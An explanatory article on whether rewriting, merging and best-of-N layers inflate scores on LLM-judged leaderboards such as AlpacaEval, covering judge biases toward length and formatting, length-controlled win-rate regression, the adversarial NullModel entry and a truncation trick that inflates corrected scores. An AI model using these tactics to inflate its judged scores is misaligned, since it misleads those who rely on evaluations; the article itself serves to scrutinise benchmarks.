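# Can post-processing layers game automatic preference leaderboards?

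## How the leaderboards score answers and what an added layer changes

An automatic preference leaderboard ranks language models by having another language model, the judge, choose the better of two answers to a prompt. Developers turned to such judges because many chatbot requests, such as writing a cover letter, have no answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive. For AlpacaEval, the best-studied of these leaderboards, a thousand comparisons cost $300 with crowd-workers and under $14 with an early version of its GPT-4 judge.

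The judge reads only text, and a developer can change that text after the model has written it. A second model may polish each answer, or a program may draw sixteen answers and keep one. Either layer may raise the score without changing the underlying model. Readers cannot tell from the score whether the answers improved or only moved closer to what the judge favours.

### One prompt through AlpacaEval 2.0

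AlpacaEval 2.0 consists of 805 instructions from several public datasets, each with a stored answer from GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model. GPT-4 Turbo is the baseline against which the leaderboard compares every system.

An instruction might ask at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mont Blanc. After the tested model answers, a script sends the judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, a prompt containing the instruction, the new answer and the baseline's answer. The two answers appear in random order so that neither side gains a consistent advantage from position. The script reads the probability that the judge assigns to each verdict and records the one for the tested answer, say 0.30. If the two answers are identical, each side gets 0.5.

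The win rate is the average of these probabilities over all 805 instructions, as a percentage. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write it as

winrate(m, b) = 100 · E_x[ f(z_m, z_b, x) ]

Here x is an instruction, z_m and z_b are the answers of the tested model m and the baseline b, and f is the judge's probability of preferring z_m. The baseline scores 50 against itself, and swapping the two sides turns a win rate of 30 into one of 70. The board still shows the raw win rate, but since 2024 it has sorted entries by a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if the tested answers were as long as the baseline's.

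The judge has no answer key, so a wrong temperature for Mont Blanc lowers the model's score only if the judge notices it. The average also doesn't show how a score rose. A gain of five points means that the judge's probability went up by 0.05 on average. A layer could produce that gain by improving about 40 answers enough to move each from near 0 to near 1, or by correcting nothing and raising the judge's probability by 0.05 on every prompt.

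### Relatives with other prompts, grades or voters

Arena-Hard-Auto has the same basic design with harder prompts. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* introduced *BenchBuilder*, an automated pipeline that used language models to select the benchmark's 500 queries from those of real users. Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto* documents the first version, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* says the verdict has five levels, so the judge can separate a clear win from a narrow one. In MT-Bench, from 2023, GPT-4 instead grades each answer by itself on a ten-point scale, over 80 questions that each have a follow-up.

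Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, collects votes from people, who each type a prompt and compare answers from two unnamed models. Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. This gives each competitor a strength score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one competitor beats the other. Dubois and colleagues treat the votes as a "silver standard" that AlpacaEval should approximate cheaply.

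Human votes need correcting too. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 Arena found that voters in one new stream favoured the answer on the left, and that models did better when the earlier turns of the conversation came from a model by the same developer. Arena added a term to its statistical model for each effect. Style also sways human voters, as it does judge models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed when LMSYS, which then ran the site, corrected for length and markdown formatting.

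### Which boards are in use in late 2026

AlpacaEval is no longer a current ranking. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's glossary page, the official table was last updated almost two years ago, on December 27, 2024, so it contains no frontier model from 2025 or 2026. The project's website, Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, still invited new entries in September 2025. The software gets occasional maintenance, including an option, added in August 2025, to use GPT-4.1 as judge. Scores from that judge are not comparable with the published ones.

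The testing company Artificial Analysis currently runs several judge-based comparisons. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes GDPval-AA v2.1, in which models carry out 220 professional tasks and submit files such as documents and spreadsheets. For each pair of submissions, the company samples one judge from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. It compares submissions with one another rather than with a fixed opponent, then uses a Bradley-Terry fit to turn the results into ratings, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash set at 1600. Code2Video-AA, a test of short videos that models compose in code, uses a single judge, Gemini 4 Argon.

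AA-Briefcase v1.1, which makes up 15% of the company's main index, is the most relevant of these to this question. The same panel compares submissions separately on analysis quality and on presentation, and pass/fail checks against a rubric make up a third component. A layer that only tidied the slides should mainly affect the presentation score, which is meant to reward tidiness.

EQ-Bench, which is separate from Artificial Analysis, ranks creative writing. According to CodeSOTA, a site that aggregates benchmarks, a Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge scores each piece against a rubric and then compares pieces in pairs, with measures against length bias. Arena is also now partly automated. Its ranking of AI agents, launched in June 2026, uses behavioural signals such as retries and user disapproval. Since October, Arena has used a judge model to identify which command-line calls count as failures in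 one of those signals. Klu considers Arena-Hard-Auto and Arena better maintained than AlpacaEval.

AlpacaEval still deserves most of the attention here because its prompts, answers and judgments are public, and developers submitted many systems with added layers to it. But its judge dates from 2023. A weakness in that judge is a reason to test the 2026 panels for it, but they may not share it.

### Three kinds of wrapper

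A contributor to AlpacaEval submits a file of answers, the judge's verdicts on them and a short configuration file. The contributor may generate the answers outside the project's own software, in which case the configuration leaves the generating function blank. The maintainers rerun an entry and mark it "verified" only if it reaches the top five and its developer asks them to. Even then, they confirm only that a given script produces answers with that score, and the script may call one model or several. By contrast, Artificial Analysis runs every model on GDPval-AA in its own software, so a developer could add a layer only by building it into the service that Artificial Analysis calls.

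A wrapper is any step that a developer adds around an unchanged model, and AlpacaEval has entries of each main kind.

- Rewriting. A second model takes the prompt and the first model's answer and writes an edited answer. Tatsu Lab's *Releases* lists an entry that joins Claude 3 Opus to Aligner-2B, a small model trained to correct other models' answers.
- Merging. A model reads several answers to the same prompt and composes a new one from them. SelfMoA, which takes all its drafts from one model, is an example, and with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model underneath it heads Klu's list of the top non-adversarial entries.
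- Selecting. The system draws many answers and a scoring model picks one. PairRM, a small ranking model, does this in an entry that chooses the best of sixteen.

A selector writes nothing, so every fact in its output comes from the upstream model, which wrote the original answers. It may still favour long or heavily formatted candidates. A rewriter can add knowledge that the upstream model lacked, in which case part of the credit for a better answer belongs to the rewriter. It can also introduce new errors. A merging model chooses among drafts and writes new text, so it can have any of these effects.

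The Mont Blanc question shows how differently two edits can treat the same answer. Water boils at about 85 °C up there.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Upstream answer | About 95 °C. The air is thinner up there, so water boils at a lower temperature. |
| After a style-only rewrite | Great question! On the summit of Mont Blanc, water boils at **about 95 °C**. **Why?** The air is thinner at that altitude, so water boils at a lower temperature. |
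| After a correction of fact | About 85 °C. The air is thinner up there, so water boils at a lower temperature. |

The style-only rewrite nearly doubles the length, adds bold type and a friendly opening, and leaves the error in place. The correction changes one digit. Substance means whether what an answer says is correct, complete, relevant and safe. Style means length, formatting, tone and wording, to the extent that these can vary without changing the content.

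That last condition matters because real edits usually change an answer's style and quality together. If the rewriter had added that pasta takes longer to cook at altitude, the answer would have been longer but also more complete for some readers. Formatting can also improve an answer, as when numbered steps make a repair guide easier to follow.

### Where a gain can come from

Developers hope that an added layer will raise scores by improving the content of answers. A rewriting layer may correct a wrong number or supply a missing step, and a selector may find the one correct draft among sixteen. How much these improvements raise the score depends on the judge. AlpacaEval's maintainers checked verdicts by hand and concluded that automatic judges give more weight to an answer's style than to its content, including its factual accuracy.

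Length is the best-documented alternative. When one answer was clearly longer than the other, the GPT-4 judge in AlpacaEval's first version chose the longer one 68% of the time. Human annotators did so 64% of the time, though the maintainers suspect that this reflects how they collected the annotations more than what people want. The judge agreed with the majority of annotators on 69.2% of comparisons, while a rule that always picks the longer answer agreed on 62.2%. Most layers that expand an answer will therefore get some credit for length, whatever they add.

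Formatting and tone have a similar effect. The same judge preferred an answer with a list to one without in 69% of cases, while the annotators did so in 61%. Wording may also matter, because the maintainers found signs that judges favour text from models similar to themselves. If so, a rewriter from the judge's family could raise scores just by rephrasing every answer in its own words.

Some gains are due to chance. In the maintainers' sample table for the first version, models with win rates between 15% and 72% have standard errors of 1.2 to 1.7 points. At the top of the 2024 board, adding SelfMoA merging to a fine-tuned Gemma model changed its raw win rate from 77.83% to 77.59% and its length-controlled win rate from 76.73% to 78.54%. Either change could be due to chance. A prompt-by-prompt comparison would be the right test, since both entries answered the same 805 instructions.

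The more versions a developer tries, the more chance inflates the best score. If twenty equally good rewriting prompts are tested and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the top scorer will on average look almost two points better than it is. Errors on a shared set of instructions are not fully independent, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the bias is always upward.

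These sources of gain usually occur together. Dubois and colleagues list a raw win rate of 21.8% for a system called Samba-CoE-v0.2 and 27.0% for its best-of-16 version, whose answers are about 7% longer on average. These two results don't show how much of the 5.2-point difference came from better drafts and how much from longer ones.

### Gaming without intent

Gaming here means raising a score without improving what the leaderboard is meant to measure. It can happen unintentionally, as when a developer tests ten instructions for a rewriting model and keeps the one with the highest win rate. If the judge favors answers with lists, the winning instruction will probably be one that produces lists. The score is then inflated, even if the developer believes the answers got better.

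Dubois and colleagues define a narrower property, calling a metric "length gameable" if simply prompting a model to be more or less verbose changes the result significantly. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible raised its raw win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 64.3%. An ordinary user might make the same request with no leaderboard in mind. NullModel, by contrast, is an entry its makers designed to show that the benchmark can be gamed. Klu lists its length-controlled win rate as 86.46%, the highest in the table.

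The definition leaves open what a leaderboard is meant to measure. A layer that gives answers a layout readers prefer makes a real improvement, and games nothing, if the aim is to predict which answers people will like, but it distorts the results if the aim is to compare what models know and can do. Dubois and colleagues lean towards the second aim. They want evaluations to put content before style, and they note that users usually take a score to describe a model, when it describes a whole system, including the prompt. On that view, even a wrapper that makes answers more accurate can mislead if its score appears under the upstream model's name alone. The Aligner and SelfMoA entries avoid this by naming both the wrapper and the upstream model.

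## What builders report: leaderboard gains from added layers

In May 2024 the highest-ranked entry on AlpacaEval 2.0 combined two models. GPT-4 Turbo wrote each answer, and Aligner-2B, a two-billion-parameter rewriting layer, edited it. The pair had a length-controlled win rate of 58.3%, against 55.0% for GPT-4 Turbo alone. Both results used the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The baseline, which scores 50%, is an older version. Aligner's developers published enough detail for readers to check their explanation of the gain against their own numbers.

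### How Aligner learns to correct

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted to improve a model's answers without changing the model itself. Outsiders usually can't change commercial models. The team gathered 27,000 questions and had open models such as Alpaca-7B and Vicuna answer them. To make the answers more helpful, harmless and honest, GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, paid annotators 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat 7%. The team kept answers that already met the guidelines, which presumably explains most of the remainder.

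The result was a training set of 50,000 triples, each with a question x, an original answer y_o and a corrected answer y_c. Training adjusts the weights φ of the rewriting model μ to minimise

−E[ log μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x) ]

The quantity inside the logarithm is the probability that the layer gives to the editor's version after reading the question and the original answer. The formula omits the upstream model π because training doesn't change it. The whole system can reach y_c through many possible drafts, so its total probability of producing y_c is at least the probability of the single route through y_o, which is μ(y_c | y_o, x) · π(y_o | x). Taking negative logarithms gives an upper bound on the whole system's loss, with one term for μ and one for π. The π term is constant, so lowering the μ term lowers the bound.

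Training starts with a warm-up phase in which the "correction" in each triple is the original answer, so the layer learns to copy it. The layer then trains on real corrections. Because it copies by default, it should leave good answers mostly unchanged. Ji and colleagues tried warm-up sets of 2% to 50% of the training data and found that the warm-up improved results on two safety datasets.

The loss covers every word of the editor's version, whether the edit corrects a fact or changes the tone, so the layer learns the editors' style along with their corrections. The most frequent editor was GPT-4, and AlpacaEval's judge is also a GPT-4 model.

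### Three Aligner entries on one board

*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024), a paper on a different training method, reproduces the AlpacaEval leaderboard of May 22, 2024, which includes three upstream models with Aligner-2B added.

| Upstream model | Length-controlled: alone | With Aligner-2B | Raw: alone | With Aligner-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 55.0% | 58.3% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
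| Claude 3 Opus | 40.5% | 41.8% | 29.1% | 34.5% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 36.6% | 36.7% | 26.5% | 31.8% |

Aligner added more than five points to the raw win rates of Claude 3 Opus and Qwen1.5-72B, but the length correction removed most or all of that gain. It barely changed GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate but raised the corrected one by 3.3 points. Length would explain both patterns if Aligner lengthened the Claude and Qwen answers and shortened the GPT-4 Turbo answers, though this is an inference from the win rates.

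In their abstract and conclusion, Ji and colleagues quote only the GPT-4 Turbo result, the largest of the three corrected gains, which average about 1.6 points. They also say that GPT-4 Turbo with the added layer overtook GPT-4o, which had a corrected win rate of 57.5%. On raw win rate, GPT-4o was still ahead, by 51.3% to 46.8%.

### What the developers' own tests found

Ji and colleagues tested Aligner in three sizes on eleven upstream models, mostly by comparing each corrected answer with the original. They report

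ω = (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties) · 100%

The reported percentage increase in helpfulness or harmlessness is a net preference, not a measure of how much better the answers became. If ties count as half a win, +27.7% means the corrected answers had a win rate of about 64% against the originals.

The table gives net preferences for the seven-billion-parameter version, Aligner-7B, on four of the upstream models. The empathy column uses messages from people who feel angry, proud or lonely. Ji and colleagues label the dialogue-summary column "reasoning". BeaverTails and HarmfulQA contain prompts on harmful topics, and their columns show helpfulness. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The last column gives the average answer length before and after correction, from a separate analysis with an unstated Aligner size.

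| Upstream model | Empathy | Dialogue summary | BeaverTails | HarmfulQA | TruthfulQA | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +27.7% | +6.2% | +18.6% | +16.3% | −1.2% | 80 → 128 |
| Claude 2 | +90.4% | +10.4% | +58.4% | +69.4% | +2.0% | 26 → 90 |
| Alpaca-7B | +99.4% | +78.7% | +34.9% | +38.2% | +11.8% | 67 → 66 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +95.0% | +70.1% | +5.2% | −6.6% | +9.1% | 286 → 210 |

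Aligner noticeably improved the truthfulness of Alpaca-7B, a weak model. All three sizes of Aligner made GPT-4 slightly less truthful, by 0.2% to 1.2%, although Ji and colleagues write that Aligner-7B improved GPT-4 on all five dimensions they tested. A seven-billion-parameter model might be able to correct Alpaca's factual errors but not GPT-4's. The judges still preferred Aligner's edits of GPT-4's answers on empathy and on both sets of harmful prompts, mostly for reasons other than better facts.

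Aligner-7B improved GPT-4's results less on tests with known answers than on MT-Bench, where a model grades the answers. The gain was 5% on MT-Bench, compared with 0.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 0.1% on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. With Llama2-7B-Chat as the upstream model, the MATH gain was 12.8%, so the layer can make answers more accurate when the upstream model has room to improve.

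Safety is also part of substance, and GPT-4's harmlessness scores improved by 25.8% on BeaverTails and 28.0% on HarmfulQA. But these gains can't account for much of the leaderboard result, because AlpacaEval's maintainers warn that their benchmark doesn't assess safety.

Ji and colleagues report two different averages for Aligner-7B's gain in helpfulness, without naming the datasets behind either. The abstract gives 68.9%, which is the mean of the empathy column (82.5% across all eleven models) and the dialogue-summary column (55.2%). The main text gives 21.9%, which is the mean of the helpfulness columns for BeaverTails (27.6%) and HarmfulQA (16.1%). The mean of all four columns is about 45%. The abstract's figure therefore depends heavily on empathy, which the judges were asked to assess largely by warmth of tone.

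In one published example, a parent writes that their daughter has watched YouTube against the rules. Alpaca-7B answers in one sentence that the parent should take away her tablet privileges. Aligner-7B's version is five sentences long. It opens with sympathy for the parent's anger, then suggests an honest conversation and a way for the girl to earn the privileges back. The advice is arguably better, but the answer is also longer and kinder, and a single preference judgment doesn't show which of these differences led to it.

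In another example, the added text contributes almost nothing. A user is proud of a shelf made from odd parts, and Llama2-70B-Chat congratulates them. Aligner-13B copies the opening sentences of that reply word for word, then appends a rambling offer of "support & encouragement along the way".

### Who judged, and what happened to length

GPT-4 judged each comparison first and wrote out its reasoning. Crowd-workers then checked its verdicts, and quality inspectors who checked samples of their work agreed with them 82% of the time. These verdicts are weaker evidence than independent human votes, because someone who has just read GPT-4's argument for one answer may find it hard to prefer the other.

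Ji and colleagues also ran a double-blind human evaluation of Aligner-2B on four upstream models. People preferred the corrected GPT-4 answers for helpfulness by a net 14.0%, close to the 12.5% from GPT-4's judgments. For harmlessness, the net preference was 25.4% from people and 29.2% from GPT-4. The judge model's biases therefore don't fully explain the gains.

But the human check is narrower than it first appears. Its caption lists three datasets, yet the GPT-4 figures for helpfulness and harmlessness exactly match the main table's HarmfulQA columns for all four models. The check doesn't include the empathy prompts, where Aligner gained most. People also tend to prefer longer answers, so their agreement with GPT-4 doesn't rule out an effect of length.

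Ji and colleagues point out that corrected answers are not always longer. Answers from seven of the eleven upstream models got shorter after correction. Alpaca-7B's answers stayed the same length and still won almost every empathy comparison. Llama2-70B-Chat's answers shrank by about a quarter and won nearly as often. GPT-4 was also instructed to watch for verbose and redundant answers when judging helpfulness.

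The three commercial models all gave longer answers after correction. GPT-4's grew by about 60%, and Claude 2's more than tripled. Claude 2 also had the largest helpfulness gains of all eleven models on both sets of harmful prompts, but only a 2.0% gain in truthfulness. Its original answers averaged just 26 units in length, so many were probably bare refusals. Adding an explanation can make a refusal more useful, or just longer. When a user asked GPT-4 for brothels in Tokyo, it declined in one short sentence. Aligner-13B's version also declined, but took a paragraph and brought in minors, whom the user had not mentioned.

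Ji and colleagues compared Aligner with other ways of improving answers, but they didn't run the test that would help most, a placebo rewrite in which the same rewriting model rephrases an answer under instructions to improve nothing. If judges also preferred the placebo version to the original, part of the gain would come from the rewriter's wording. The warm-up model can't serve as the placebo because it is meant to copy the answer unchanged.

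### Self-critique as a rival

A developer can also ask the upstream model to criticise and revise its own answer, which is called self-critique. Ji and colleagues tested this along with revision prompts from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model revise its answers against written principles. The helpfulness figures are averages across BeaverTails and HarmfulQA.

| Upstream model | Constitutional AI prompts | Self-critique | Aligner-7B |
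|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +20.0% | +26.6% | +17.5% |
| Alpaca2-7B | +20.0% | +30.1% | +36.6% |
| Beaver-7B | +5.0% | +12.8% | +15.4% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | −0.5% | +15.0% | +17.8% |

Aligner was ahead on the three open models. On GPT-4, both rivals beat it in helpfulness, but it did better in harmlessness, at 26.9% against 15.3% for self-critique. Ji and colleagues' summary that Aligner surpasses these methods in helpfulness and harmlessness is therefore too strong for GPT-4.

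Self-critique gives GPT-4 no new information, so its gain must come either from better use of the information GPT-4 already had, such as correcting a slip or adding an omitted point, or from presentation that the judge scored higher. The second explanation is a serious possibility because GPT-4 was both the reviser and the first judge. To be credited with improving a strong model, a trained layer should at least outperform asking that model to try again.

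A successor, *Stream Aligner* (2025), corrects one sentence at a time. The layer reads the question, the answer so far and the newest sentence, then either copies that sentence or rewrites it. Its developers evaluated it on GPT-4 preferences and on mathematics accuracy, which a friendlier tone cannot raise.

### Merging several answers

Reported gains were much larger for the merging systems. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had six open models answer each prompt. Each model then read all six answers and wrote a new one, and Qwen1.5-110B merged this second round into a final answer. The system's length-controlled win rate averaged 65.1% over three runs, compared with 43.9% for Qwen1.5-110B alone.

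When GPT-4o wrote the final answer instead, the corrected win rate was almost the same, at 65.7%, but the raw win rate rose from 59.8% to 78.7%. GPT-4o's merged answers were probably much longer. This version of the merging system beat GPT-4o alone by 27.4 points on the raw measure and 8.2 on the corrected one, so the choice of measure can more than triple the reported improvement.

Wang and colleagues took a simpler two-layer version apart, always with Qwen1.5-110B as the merging model.

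| What Qwen1.5-110B received | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (Qwen answers alone) | 43.9% |
| One draft | 47.8% |
| Six drafts from one model, apparently Qwen itself | 56.7% |
| One draft from each of six models | 61.3% |
| Six drafts from WizardLM 8x22B | 63.8% |

Drafts from a single model produced roughly three quarters of the gain from 43.9% to 61.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on other models' knowledge. Merging several drafts can still make an answer more complete or remove a mistake that appears in only one draft.

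The choice of merging model mattered even more. Given the same six drafts, the merging models scored between 41.5% (dbrx-instruct) and 61.3% (Qwen1.5-110B). Some of this gap must come from skill at picking out the good parts of the drafts, and some may come from Qwen writing in a style the judge scores highly.

Wang and colleagues also had Qwen1.5-110B pick one draft without rewriting it, and the merging system did significantly better. They suggest that the merging model may be doing sophisticated aggregation. This is plausible, but a model that only picks a draft can neither combine content nor change the wording, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. The merging prompt contains instructions to write a well-structured "refined, accurate, and comprehensive reply". The paper's best evidence for a gain in substance comes from FLASK, a benchmark with separate scores for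 twelve skills. The system improved on Qwen1.5-110B in correctness, factuality and completeness, among others, and did slightly worse on conciseness.

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) followed up on the single-model result. Its system, Self-MoA, outperformed mixtures of different models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, which is consistent with the WizardLM row above. But on the final leaderboard, Self-MoA barely changed the fine-tuned Gemma model's score, possibly because fine-tuning had already brought the model close to what the judge prefers.

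Some later layers are explicitly adapted to the benchmark. *RMoA* (2025), another variant of Mixture-of-Agents, assigns roles to its models. For AlpacaEval 2.0, these include a researcher concerned with bias in automated assessment and a data scientist who separates model capabilities from response length. This expertise is little help in writing a cover letter or planning a meal, so any gain that came from these roles would be weak evidence of how the system handles ordinary requests.

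### Choosing the best of many answers

In January 2024, Snorkel AI (2024) announced second place on AlpacaEval 2.0, behind GPT-4 Turbo. The company credited its customisation methods and stressed that it had used "only an open-source 7B parameter model". However, the leaderboard entry labels the model "+best-of-16", so the score reflects both the model and the selector that chose among 16 responses.

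This entry's standing also depended heavily on the raw measure. On the May 2024 board, its raw win rate was 34.9%, above Claude 3 Opus's 29.1%, but after the length correction it had 30.0% and Claude 3 Opus had 40.5%. The correction doesn't lower the win rate of every entry that uses selection. The best-of-16 version of Samba-CoE rose from 27.0% raw to 31.5% corrected.

Storm-7B provides a cleaner comparison because the same leaderboard lists it with and without beam search. In beam search, a model keeps several of the most probable partial answers as it writes and outputs the most probable complete one. With ten candidates, Storm-7B rose from 48.9% to 51.8% on the length-corrected measure and from 52.5% to 55.4% on the raw one. This method uses no second model, and the equal gains suggest that length was not the main cause. The answers may still have differed in formatting or tone as well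 as in content.

### Community scores and verified scores

Ji and colleagues label the 58.3% a "community report", meaning AlpacaEval's maintainers had not verified it. Klu lists the same status for the top five non-adversarial entries on the final board, including two Self-MoA systems and Shopee's SlimMoA, which had a corrected win rate of 77.45%. The maintainers offered verification to few entries, so the lack of it does not suggest dishonesty.

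Verification is also more awkward for a layered system. The developer must supply a script that runs without a local graphics processor, plus temporary keys for any online models it calls, so the developers of a small rewriting model would probably have to host it online. If the maintainers accept, the score from their rerun replaces the community score.

A rerun can confirm the composite system's score but can't show why it rose, because the same judge, with the same preferences, scores the same kind of answers.

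## Length-controlled win rates and style control

The length-controlled win rates quoted so far come from a statistical model that Dubois and colleagues fitted to the judge's verdicts. A post-processing layer that edits every answer can break some of the model's assumptions.

### How the regression works

An entry can beat the baseline because its answers are better or because they are longer. Dubois and colleagues call the influence of length an indirect effect and everything else the direct effect. The corrected win rate estimates the direct effect, which includes formatting, tone and wording as well as content.

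To separate the two effects, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. A logistic regression adds up several terms and converts the total into a probability, with a total of zero giving 50%. The predicted probability that model m beats baseline b on instruction x is

logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_{m,b} · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the entry's general advantage over the baseline, whatever the instruction and whatever the lengths.

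In the length term, d is the length of the entry's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. Its value is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and only 0.96 for an answer two standard deviations longer. The coefficient φ is the strength of the length effect for this entry.

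The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than at others. If the baseline is strong at coding, for instance, most entries will lose more often on coding prompts. In this term, γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x, and each model's ψ is how much that difficulty affects it. Including the term makes the other estimates more precise.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the 805 difficulty values once, from all entries together. They then fit only θ, φ and ψ for each entry, because the baseline never changes and its own values drop out. Adding a new entry therefore doesn't change the existing scores.

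When two answers are equally long, d is zero, and so is the whole length term. Dubois and colleagues delete that term and average the remaining prediction over all instructions:

winrate_LC(m, b) = 100 · E_x[ logistic( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ) ]

The result is still a win rate, with the same symmetry between the two sides.

Each entry is fitted separately, so the corrected gain from a wrapper is the difference between two estimates. For example, the scores for GPT-4 Turbo with and without Aligner may use different values of φ.

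### A worked example

Suppose a rewriting layer produces an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, for an instruction whose difficulty term is zero. If the model term is 0.2 and the length coefficient φ is 0.8, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61, and the total is 0.81. The logistic function turns this into a raw win rate of 69%. Without the length term, the total is 0.2 and the corrected win rate is 55%.

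Suppose the layer also adds headings and bold type, and the judge's preference for them adds 0.3 to the total even when the answers are equally long. The regression has no formatting term, so this 0.3 goes into the model term.

| Layer | Model term | Length term | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthens the answer | 0.2 | 0.61 | 69% | 55% |
| Lengthens and formats it | 0.5 | 0.61 | 75% | 62% |

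The correction removes the effect of the extra words but not the effect of the headings. The 62% therefore still includes seven points that came from formatting, so it doesn't measure content alone.

### The verbosity test

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by changing only the prompt. They ran six models with no special instruction, with a request for as much detail as possible, and with a request to be concise while keeping all necessary information. The GPT-4 Turbo in this table is the November 2023 preview, which is also the baseline. All figures are percentages.

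| Model | Concise: raw | Corrected | Standard: raw | Corrected | Detailed: raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
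| Alpaca-7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

The correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's scores from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6% and removed almost all of the variation in Mixtral's. Claude 2.1's range narrowed only from 15.2 points to 12.1. GPT-3.5 Turbo's range widened slightly in points, although it shrank relative to the model's scores, which the correction raised.

Five of the six models still scored higher when asked for detail. Claude 2.1 gained 5.0 corrected points from one added sentence in its prompt, more than any of the three Aligner entries gained over its upstream model. Part of Claude's gain may be a real improvement, since detailed answers can be more complete, and part may be a length effect that the regression missed. A developer who claims a corrected gain of two or three points for a new layer should first check what the upstream model scores when asked for more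 detail.

The length correction raised models with short answers across the leaderboard. The baseline's answers average 2,049 characters. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averages 1,140 and climbed 20 places, while Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM averages 2,521 and fell eight. The best-of-16 version of Samba-CoE also gained because its answers were shorter than the baseline's.

Dubois and colleagues also compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's, using 38 models that appear on both boards. With length control, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test of the improvement gave a p-value of 0.07, so chance is unlikely to explain it but can't be ruled out. A ranking can also match human voters' preferences while sharing their biases.

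### Content that needs length

Some improvements require a longer answer, such as when a layer adds a missing safety warning to a repair guide. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes readers want to compare answers as if they had the same length, which is the wrong comparison for a reader who wanted the warning.

The regression uses only the number of characters and the verdict, so the fall from 69% to 55% in the worked example would be the same whether the extra words were a necessary step or padding. If a layer completes a third of the answers and leaves the others alone, and the completed answers then win more often than the rest, the regression will attribute much of their advantage to length and the correction will remove it.

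A small gain after length correction is ambiguous. The correction removed most of Aligner's raw gain on Claude 3 Opus, but the corrected score alone can't show whether the removed part came from the judge's preference for long answers or from useful additions that made the answers longer.

### When every answer gets longer

The opposite error is also a risk, especially with wrappers. The regression needs both long and short answers from an entry to estimate the effect of length, and a layer that expands every answer may not provide both.

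If all 805 of the invented layer's answers are exactly one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is the same for every instruction. The verdicts then determine only the sum of the length and model terms, 0.81, so different values of φ fit them equally well. If φ is zero, the model term is 0.81 and the corrected win rate is 69%. If φ is 0.8, the model term is 0.2 and the corrected win rate is 55%. If φ is 1.33, the model term is −0.2 and the corrected win rate is 45%.

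Real answers vary more than this, so the regression can usually produce an estimate. But if hardly any answers are as short as the baseline's, the estimate is an extrapolation. The tanh function makes this worse because, when every answer is at least two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, its values all lie between 0.96 and 1, which leaves almost no variation to fit.

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe this as a violation of positivity, a standard condition in causal inference. To estimate a treatment's effect, a researcher must observe treated and untreated cases among every kind of subject. Here the treatment is length and the subjects are models. AlpacaEval doesn't check whether an entry meets the condition.

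They suspected the problem in one of their own results. They had trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and its own answers grew by 1,883 characters on average. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 7.0 points. On MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, its best gain was 2.5 points on one version of the test and 5.1 on another. They trained a second model on GPT-4 Turbo's light revisions of Llama's answers. It gained more on both versions of MixEval-Hard (7.7 and 6.0 points) but less on AlpacaEval (5.1 points).

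Under-correction for length would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove it. The two benchmarks test different skills, and longer answers did not always raise scores. Another version of the model, whose answers grew by more than 12,000 characters, lost 22 points on the corrected measure.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting a model for shorter or longer answers when its unprompted answers don't vary enough in length. The developer of a rewriting layer could likewise run the layer a second time with an instruction to preserve length.

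### Truncation and two rival corrections

Post-processing can also exploit the length correction itself. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Because the short answers nearly always lost and the full-length ones nearly always won, a simple regression attributed the losses to length and predicted many more wins at equal length, giving a corrected win rate of 25.9%.

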